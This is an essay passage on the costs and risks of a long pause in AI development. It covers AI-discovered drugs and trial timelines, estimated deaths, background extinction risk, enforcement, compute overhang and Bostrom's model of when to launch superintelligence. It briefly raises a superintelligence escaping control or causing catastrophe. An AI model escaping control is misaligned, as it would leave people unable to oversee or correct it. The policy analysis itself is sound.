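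A new drug starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target and is safe enough to swallow or inject. The developer tests it in animals, then in people in three phases, and asks a regulator to approve it. Even after approval, patients need a doctor who will prescribe it and someone to pay for it.

Rentosertib has gone further through these steps than any other drug for which AI found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, gave it to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September.

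AI greatly shortened the early work. *Behind the Paper*, an article by the drug's developers, puts the early stage of AI-driven discovery at about 13 months, which is 17 to 35 months shorter than the industry average of two and a half to four years. But *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the target at the end of 2019 and doesn't expect approval until September 2030, almost 11 years later. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, said that once a company has a molecule to develop, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." If researchers found a new target today and moved at the same pace, they would have an approved drug in the autumn of 2037, about a year after the end of Amodei's ten years.

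In Phase 3, the company plans to spend 26 months recruiting 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, or roughly one patient per site every four months. The last patient will then take the drug or a placebo for a year. Analysis, paperwork and the regulator's review will take another 10 months. The biology of the disease fixes only the year of treatment, so better recruitment and faster paperwork could in principle save much of the other three years.

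| Step | Usual time | What more intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 2.5–4 years | Most of it |
| Animal tests | Months to years | Some, if cell models or simulations can replace animals |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | Little |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | Recruitment, and repeated attempts if better targets fail less often |
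| Phase 3: does it work in many patients? | 1–4 years | Recruitment and the size of the trial |
| Approval | About 6–12 months | Paperwork |
| Access | Years, or decades in poor countries | Little, except by making drugs cheaper |

Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a drug worked four times as well, a trial of 1,600 patients could shrink to 100. Regulators also move faster when a treatment is clearly good. They authorised the first mRNA vaccines for Covid within about nine months, though Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

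This is a good argument about proving that a drug works, but a weaker one about proving that it is safe. However well a drug works, a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000 has only a 27% chance of appearing among 320 people taking it (1 − 0.999^320 ≈ 0.27). The Covid vaccines were also a special case, because the virus was spreading so fast that 170 of some 43,000 volunteers in one trial were infected within a few months. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's may have to wait many years for enough people to develop the disease.

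Researchers could avoid waiting for people to get ill by finding an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei thinks finding such signs of ageing may be the most important step towards longer lives. But showing that a sign is reliable takes at least one study that follows people until they get ill or die.

### What AI has achieved in the clinic

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that, as of October, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for an existing pill. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of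 the FDA's decision. Whether zasocitinib would count as the first AI drug is debatable, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

During the Covid pandemic, the company BenevolentAI used AI to search medical papers and data, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Clinical trials confirmed that it helped Covid patients, according to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*. Finding a new use for an existing drug was much quicker than inventing one, since doctors already knew how to use baricitinib safely.

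For new drugs, the best evidence is the share that passes each phase of clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues examined drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they found 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate of 87% is well above the usual rate, but the Phase 2 rate of 40% is ordinary. Because the Phase 2 figure is based on only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%.

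Newer figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three years, a far higher rate than for comparable drugs developed without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare the groups there. Across the industry, drug development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the previous decade.

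*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help in Phase 1 trials but not in Phase 2. Success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, which has to be safe and stay in the body for long enough. AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether the target matters to the disease, and AI doesn't yet seem to be better than people at judging that.

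Better judgement would help most in Phase 2. The FDA says about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, so about 6% get through all three (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275). Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate would raise that to almost 13%, while getting every drug through Phase 1 would raise it only to 9%.

### The sceptics' case

Many biologists have heard promises like Amodei's before. By his own account, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have worked on biology for 30 years with good results, but have not transformed the field as people had hoped. A common complaint is that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality.

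Some researchers doubt that AI deserves credit even for the Phase 1 results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, the companies may simply have chosen easier projects. A fair test would compare AI drugs with other drugs aimed at equally well-understood targets.

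Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, reviewed the evidence and found that AI may cut the time for early discovery by 30% to 70%. But they found that a drug entering trials has about an 8% to 12% chance of approval, the same as before. They are also cautious about AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. Proteins move and change shape as they work, and AlphaFold doesn't model this well. It also has trouble with proteins in cell membranes, which are the targets of about half of today's drugs.

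Specialised programs are improving quickly, though. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company backed by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that its newest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. The company raised $5 billion in November, but it has reported only laboratory results so far and hasn't tested its drugs in people.

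*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that developers dropped DSP-1181, an early drug designed with AI, after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe. Rentosertib could also fail. Insilico Medicine reported that patients on the best dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, which is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. However, the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups.

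The sceptics are right about the record so far, but that record is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. Most of the drugs in these studies came from systems much less capable than today's, and nobody has yet tried the virtual biologist he describes. A drug that today's best models helped to design this year would not normally finish Phase 2 until around 2030, so the forecast could be true without any sign of it in the statistics. Still, its supporters can't point to cured patients, so their case depends on an argument about how discoveries happen.

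AI has helped more directly in diagnosis. Khairil and colleagues count more than 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 2025. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, since some would never have caused harm. But doctors can use this kind of AI now, whereas they would have to wait ten years for a new drug.

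### Counting the deaths

People who oppose a pause often start with the number of people who would die during it. Bostrom puts it at 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 18.6 billion over 300 years if the rate stays the same. More than half of those people have not been born yet.

This greatly overstates the harm of a pause. Even with AI, people would still die in accidents, wars and murders, and of diseases that doctors can already cure. Antibiotics for tuberculosis have existed since the 1940s, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly because patients are poor and clinics are far away or badly run.

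Demographers have estimated that abolishing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy in rich countries, because most people who avoided it would be old and would soon die of something else. Much larger gains in life expectancy depend on slowing ageing, which is the least certain of Amodei's forecasts.

Other medicine would also advance during a pause. Amodei notes that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half and that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued, cancer death rates would fall by 87% in a century (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13) and reach his 95% after about 148 years. Rentosertib already has a competitor, admilparant, whose developers don't present it as an AI drug. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that admilparant slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 3 trial of about 1,255 people with the same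 disease. The higher of the two doses missed its goal, and the maker hasn't published the size of the effect, but patients may get admilparant before rentosertib.

A better estimate therefore depends on how much sooner AI would bring cures and how many deaths those cures would prevent. Suppose a century of medical progress would double the human lifespan, as Amodei expects. If people lived to 150 instead of 75 and the population stayed the same size, the number of deaths each year would halve, falling by 31 million. Suppose also that annual deaths fall steadily as medicine advances, and that AI could start work today.

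If AI made the century of progress in 10 years and people alone took 100, the earliest cures would come only slightly later without AI, and the last ones 90 years later. The average delay would be 45 years, and the pause would result in about 1.4 billion lives lost (45 years × 31 million lives a year). The table compares this with other assumptions.

| Assumption | How much sooner cures come with AI, on average | Extra deaths in a 300-year pause |
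|---|---|---|
| AI only speeds up early discovery | 2 years | 62 million |
| AI makes a century of progress in 10 years; people alone take 100 | 45 years | 1.4 billion |
| The same AI, but people alone find new ideas ever harder to come by | About 190 years | 5.9 billion |
| AI ends all deaths today; medicine without it never improves | 300 years | 18.6 billion |

The third row uses the earlier estimate for science, in which 300 years of research would bring only as much progress as 49 years at today's pace. Many of the cures in that row would not arrive before the pause ended. The second and third rows differ by 4.5 billion deaths, so how much medicine would lose in a very long pause depends as much on how well people would do without AI as on how good AI would be.

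Earlier years of a pause would also add more deaths than later ones. Under the assumptions in the second row, a ten-year pause followed by the same rapid progress would result in about 265 million deaths. A 30-year pause would result in about 710 million, half the total for a 300-year pause. Extending the pause beyond a century would add no more deaths, because human researchers would have caught up by then. A short pause would therefore result in far fewer deaths overall than a long one, but more per year of pause.

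All these figures leave out illness that doesn't kill. By the usual measure, about a third of the healthy life that people lose worldwide is lost to illness and disability rather than early death. Amodei estimates that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as depression, addiction and schizophrenia. Many live with them for decades, and a cure would barely change a count of deaths. Such a count also leaves out the people who give up work to look after a parent with dementia.

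The figures also assume that the AI works as intended. If it caused a catastrophe, there would be no cures to offset the deaths.

### How much would each kind of pause cost?

Under a freeze, doctors and researchers could keep using today's general-purpose models to read papers, plan experiments and write trial paperwork. They might take years to learn to use them well. The law might also let companies continue improving medical AI, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. Patients would mainly lose the virtual biologist, and with it the best hope of finding better drug targets.

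AlphaFold and the programs that read breast scans would remain legal if the law allowed only specialised AI. Researchers would lose general-purpose models, which help with almost every step of research, though perhaps no single step depends on them. Some cases would be hard to classify. BenevolentAI's search for a Covid drug had one purpose, but it relied on software that could interpret a huge number of medical papers. Isomorphic Labs combines its specialised models with AI agents that reason about biology, and a regulator might allow the models but forbid the agents.

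A ban on all thinking machines would take away tools that patients already rely on. Without AI, a clinic that had matched the Swedish radiologists' saving would have nearly 80% more reading to do (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79). Public defibrillators might also be illegal, because they determine whether a heart needs a shock, which was once a doctor's job. Chemists could presumably keep the protein shapes that AlphaFold has already predicted, since a list of shapes isn't a machine, but they couldn't use it to predict new ones.

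The next table shows roughly how much difference the speed of medical progress during the pause would make. The other assumptions, 31 million fewer deaths a year and an AI that makes a century of progress in ten years, stay the same.

| Scope of the pause | Assumed pace of medicine, compared with today | Time for a century of progress | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Twice as fast | 50 years | 620 million |
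| Specialised AI only | One and a half times as fast | 67 years | 880 million |
| No thinking machines | 20% slower | 125 years | 1.8 billion |

The assumed speeds are guesses, and the speed assumed for a freeze is probably too high. AI has cut one and a half to three years from a process that takes about eleven, and the industry as a whole hasn't become any faster. But if today's tools did double the pace, a freeze would lead to about a third as many deaths as a ban on all thinking machines.

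Medicine would lose even less from the pause if specialised AI learned to predict which drug targets matter, because drugs would then fail less often in Phase 2 without stronger general-purpose models. This might require far more data on human disease, which people could collect during the pause.

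## What dangers would a long pause itself bring?

The estimates of lives lost assume that the rest of the world would carry on safely for 300 years, and it might not. Bostrom argues that giving up superintelligence wouldn't make humanity safe, because it would still face background risk, the existential risk from sources other than AI, which adds up for as long as the pause lasts. Sam Altman once made a similar point, saying that people must either work out how to make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit", though asteroids are among the smallest of these dangers.

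### Risks that add up over time

Natural disasters would add little to the risk of human extinction during a long pause. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the maximum risk from all natural causes using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been one in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably below one in 87,000, because at that rate the chance of surviving would have been only one in ten.

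Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so its survival might be weaker evidence than it looks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias, and the simplest raised the limits by less than a factor of two. They found that the bias becomes severe only if intelligent observers can hardly ever appear sooner than humans did, which they consider implausible.

These limits don't cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear weapons. The best-known estimates for those come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which he discussed with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He estimates the chance at one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, about one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one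 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Combining all his estimates except the one for AI gives about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes its figures for engineered pandemics from a forecasting tournament. The participants included experts in the field and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

| Danger | Chance per year | Chance over 300 years |
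|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, near-certain upper limit | 0.007% | 2.1% |
| Natural causes, likely upper limit | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war, Ord | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 0.00016% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic, experts | 0.023% | 6.6% |
| Engineered pandemic, Ord | 0.034% | 9.7% |
| Everything except AI, Ord | 0.09% | 24% |
| A round figure, for comparison | 0.1% | 26% |

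In the last row, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 26% over 300 years (1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26). Over a ten-year pause, it would add up to only about 1%.

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Ord includes permanent collapse while the others count only extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts' figure is more than 140 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap comes from how likely each group thinks an engineered pandemic is in any year (0.58% against 0.08%), and the rest from how likely they think it would be to cause extinction (3.9% against 0.2%). Nobody has data that could settle the disagreement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. If his total were ten times too high, the 300-year figure would be about 3%, and if it were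 ten times too low, it would be about 94%.

Ord thinks nuclear risk has gone up since *The Precipice* came out. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and the loss of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He still knows of no scientific account of how a war with today's arsenals would lead to extinction, but larger arsenals could change that.

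### Would AI make these risks smaller?

Background risk counts against a pause only if superintelligence would have reduced it. A safe superintelligence might well do so by designing vaccines within days or helping rival countries verify arms agreements. But unless developers remove the relevant abilities, Ord expects language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism, because more people could learn how to make and release a new pathogen. Very few people want to release one, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will. A freeze would leave today's models in use, so it wouldn't undo the harm they have already made possible, but it would stop better models from adding to it. A pause might therefore lower the risk of an engineered pandemic for the first few years.

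People can also reduce background risk without stronger AI. Ord is enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could let a laboratory find an unknown virus in wastewater before anyone had symptoms. He also wants better air filters in offices and schools, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs without harming people. These would work against new pathogens as well as old ones, and they are of no use to an attacker. If such measures halved a background risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk over 300 years would fall from 26% to 14%. Governments may not fund them, though. Ord found British and American spending on biodefence after Covid disappointing from the start, whereas many people in biosecurity had expected governments to overspend at first and then lose interest.

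### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett says he thinks a lasting AI ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He compares countries that might break a ban to tax havens. Most governments would be better off if every country taxed capital properly, but they have never managed to stop a few from undercutting the rest. A country that built advanced AI despite a ban could gain far more than a tax haven does, and Barnett suggests it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

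Barnett also expects that government to end up watching individuals. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require a data centre. Using one estimate of how much computing the brain does, he argues that people should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023, and it is also the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, the effect would wear off within about a decade if hardware kept improving. To stop better algorithms as well, governments would have to restrict what researchers tell each other, which most people would regard as free speech.

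In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) fears that such a government "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so a ban could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

In an earlier essay, Bostrom set out the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, most cities would soon be destroyed. To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom imagined that everyone had to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. Computers would constantly monitor its cameras and microphones and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour, and the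 officer could send a drone or a police unit.

Supporters of a ban reply that they want to monitor a few factories and data centres, not people. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, and MIRI's draft exempts ordinary home computers. Commenters on Barnett's essay also objected that people and governments would give up the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule, so a ban that needed a police state would collapse. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. The objection is persuasive for democracies, but an autocratic government might welcome a reason to watch its citizens more closely.

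Governments can rely on inspecting factories only as long as a dangerous training run needs equipment that ordinary people don't own. Even if somebody already knew how to train a human-level AI with 10^24 operations, one of today's home computers would need one to three centuries to do it. To finish within a year, it would need a method that took 100 to 330 times fewer operations. Reaching that point would take 48 to 61 years if algorithms became 10% more efficient each year, and roughly five centuries at 1%. After that, inspecting factories would not stop people from using computers they already had at home, and governments would have to search houses or accept that the ban had failed.

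The police-state argument is therefore weak against a pause of 20 years and fairly strong against one of 300. Barnett applies it only to bans that last more than a few decades. Its strength depends largely on whether governments can slow down research. Slowing research would be far less intrusive than a freedom tag, but the researchers would still lose a good deal of freedom.

Power could also become dangerously concentrated long before home computers were powerful enough to matter. Carlsmith worries most about this if a pause leaves room for safety research and approved further development, because a few institutions may then control all the strongest AI, which nobody else would be allowed to build. A simple halt avoids some of this danger but makes the pause harder to end.

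The effects of oppressive rule might also outlast the pause. Barnett points out that East Germans remained more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after the Berlin Wall fell. This voting pattern does little harm, but more damaging effects, such as distrust and corruption, could persist in the same way.

### A sudden jump when the pause ends

A pause can stop companies from training larger models without stopping them from buying chips. The unused chips form the compute overhang that Barnett expects. Algorithmic progress makes the jump in capabilities at the end of the pause larger, because each chip can do more. The table shows how a ten-year pause would affect the most capable model a company could train with the same budget.

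| What continues during the pause | Gain from better chips | Gain from better algorithms | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms improve at their recent pace | 32-fold | 59,000-fold | 1.9 million-fold |
| Chips improve as before, algorithms by 10% a year | 32-fold | 2.6-fold | 83-fold |
| Chips stay the same, algorithms improve by 10% a year | None | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |

The first row is unrealistic, since algorithms would hardly keep improving threefold a year if nobody could train large models. The jump would only take developers to where they would have been without a pause, and probably not quite that far. The danger is that they would get there so quickly. Without a pause, society would have ten years to learn from systems of intermediate strength, including their less serious failures. Carlsmith lists this sudden jump among the ways a pause could do harm, because people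 wouldn't have adapted to any of the progress that had built up.

Belrose adds that safety researchers might not have learned much during the pause either. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly worked on theory and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thinks their research from that period was pretty bad, and that progress on alignment is almost inseparable from progress on capabilities. Safety researchers would be better off in a freeze than they were then, because they would still have the models of 2026, but studying those might not prepare them for stronger ones.

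The obvious way to limit the overhang is to restrict chip manufacturing. If governments stopped factories from making better chips, most of the jump in the table's second row would disappear. If they stopped production altogether, the stock would shrink as chips wore out, and developers would have to spend years rebuilding factories before they could train anything large. MIRI's draft treaty forbids research into better AI chips but lets factories keep making the existing kind, so the number of chips could keep growing. Those chips could run today's models for customers during the pause, and their owners could start using them for training as soon as the treaty ended.

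Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they doubled the permitted amount of training each year, an 83-fold overhang would take more than six years to use up, and they could stop raising the limit whenever something went wrong. This seems the best answer if governments are still in control when the pause ends. But if the pause collapses because a country leaves the treaty, everyone will have a reason to use all their chips at once. The longer a pause is supposed to last, the more likely it is to collapse like this.

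By the end of a long pause, regulators might also be out of practice. Ord thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Covid, when both disappointed him. He mentions the hypothesis that they could once manage such a crisis but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. An agency that had supervised an uneventful AI freeze for 60 years could have the same problem when it had to approve a new model.

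### Would anyone start again?

Some people fear that development would never resume. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, LessWrong, 30 November 2026) argues that two forces drive AI progress. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, is slow but dependable. Investment is much faster, but it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and the mood of the market. Investors scare easily, as they did over the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A pause would therefore probably bring on an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest disappear, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. Wolajacy believes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and so considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

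The argument is right that the present boom is fragile and that a pause would probably end it, but it is less clear that AI needs a boom. If chips kept improving 32-fold a decade, a project that would cost $1 trillion today would cost about $1 billion in 20 years (32^2 ≈ 1,000), and many companies and governments could pay for it without a stock market boom. Investment could presumably also return to AI after a pause. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, which considers a two-year pause, assumes that investment leaving AI would go to the next-best industry.

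AI has already recovered from two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. Governments cut funding in the 1970s after early promises failed, and the AI market collapsed in the late 1980s. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, were unfashionable for much of that time. They took off in 2012, after researchers trained one on two graphics chips designed for video games. The revival depended on decades of improvement in chips made for other purposes, though it didn't need an earlier boom or a plan to bring AI back.

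Nuclear power is a less reassuring example, which shows that an industry can restart after a generation but has to pay to relearn lost skills. For more than 30 years, nobody in the United States started building a new reactor. When construction of two reactors in Georgia began in 2013, the builders and suppliers had little recent experience, and the project finished about seven years late at more than twice its original budget.

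A company could protect its skills during a short pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a pause in which a company stops its capabilities research but moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. The company would resume training if its example didn't persuade others to stop. This could keep a team together for a few years, but not for a century.

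Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. Grace compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and they would have many chances to change their minds. If each 25-year generation had a 20% chance of deciding to resume, the chance that none did in 300 years would be about 7% (0.8^12).

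That calculation treats every generation as equally interested, although a long pause might change what people want. Barnett suggests that after centuries people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, as Butler's Erewhonians did, but he doesn't find this particularly plausible. The lost-momentum argument is strongest against a ban that also stops chip research, because neither of wolajacy's two forces would then operate. Governments therefore face a partial trade-off between these last two dangers. Letting chips improve risks a sudden jump when the pause ends, while stopping chip research makes it harder for anyone to start again.

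### A world that never builds it

A few people would welcome that outcome. In January 2024, one of them published an online post describing a future in which humans remain the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, nobody ever builds general AI, and specialised AI hardly advances beyond the programs of early 2024. Without radical life extension, everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century. The author asked why people couldn't accept the human condition, and argued that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. Most of the people the author had talked to thought such a future was undesirable.

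By 15 January the author had changed position after discussing the post with readers. In a note at the top, the author writes that permanently stopping technological progress no longer seems realistic, and that even a long pause in AI may not be feasible. The author doesn't say that either would make the world a bad place to live.

Background risk is a further problem for this vision. At Ord's estimate of 0.09% a year, humanity would have roughly a one-in-8,100 chance of surviving 10,000 years. To have an even chance, people would have to cut the risk to about 0.007% a year, around a thirteenth of that estimate, and keep it there for 400 generations without much help from AI.

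## When does the risk avoided outweigh the cost of waiting?

A pause is worthwhile if it reduces the transition risk (the one-off risk of catastrophe when someone first builds superintelligence) by enough to make up for what people lose while waiting. Estimates of the best length range from zero to many centuries, mainly because people count different losses. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, almost all of whom will die within a century unless medicine improves enormously. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, so on this view the worst loss is a catastrophe that prevents them from ever living.

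Bostrom's best-known work on existential risk takes the impersonal view. But his February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence takes the person-affecting view and finds that hurrying would often be best for people alive today. He answers Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. Without the operation, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or add many healthy years.

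### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would stop ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

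(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence didn't stop ageing and people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60). The case for taking an enormous risk therefore depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence also improved life so much that each year was worth two of today's, the limits would rise to 98.6% with a cure for ageing and 66.7% without one.

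In reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He also objected to the idea that he considers a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise and leaves out much else that people care about.

### How long would people now alive want to wait?

Most people would prefer to make superintelligence safer before building it. In the timing model, m₀ is today's death rate (1/40, or 2.5% a year), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p is the initial risk of catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

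(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), people do best to launch immediately. Otherwise, they should wait until it falls to that level, which is about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The level rises to about 69% if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because people would die of ageing faster than the research reduced the risk.

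The table gives the best waits for several initial risks.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
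| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year figure corrects an error in the paper that a LessWrong reader found by rebuilding the model. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to end the wait, while very slow research lowers it too little to justify a long one.

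These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is as valuable as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as one today. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and today's life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44% (1 − 18.2/32.6). Living forever would raise the limit only to about 45%.

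The next table adds Bostrom's refinements one at a time, starting from a 50% risk. In the last row, each extra year matters less to people who already expect a long life.

| What the model includes | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at launch in the 10% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
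| Also a life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also a declining value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The best length of wait also depends on age and health. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years, and someone with 10 years left only four months. Bostrom adds that a policy that put the worst off first would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

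### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the finished system to study. In several of his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25% over the following year, which would cut it by nearly half (0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52). The next five years, at 5% a year, would remove only 23% of the remaining risk. The best pause is therefore often between a few months and a few years, just before launch.

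This counts against freezing development now. In one scenario, superintelligence would normally become possible in five years and the initial risk is 50%. If people could choose the date, they would do best to build the system immediately and then study it for 1.3 years before using it. If the initial risk were 95%, hurrying would no longer help them.

Bostrom assumes these rates, though, and the burst of progress depends on researchers being able to study a system without losing control of it, which Scher and colleagues doubt they could do. If the first such system escaped, nobody would get the 1.3 years.

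Testing would also change the best wait, because people could launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Bostrom models a crude test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such a test can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years, at slightly higher risk. A pause that ends when tests go well is therefore better than one with a fixed length, if the people in charge act on the results.

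### Three hundred years is never

Nobody alive today would see the end of a 300-year pause, so for them it would be the same as a permanent ban, with 40 more years of life on average. Either would be better for them than building superintelligence now only if the risk were above the now-or-never limit. That limit is 97%, or 44% with discounting, or 33% if AI added only 20 years of life. Even if the risk were above the limit, a shorter pause might be better still.

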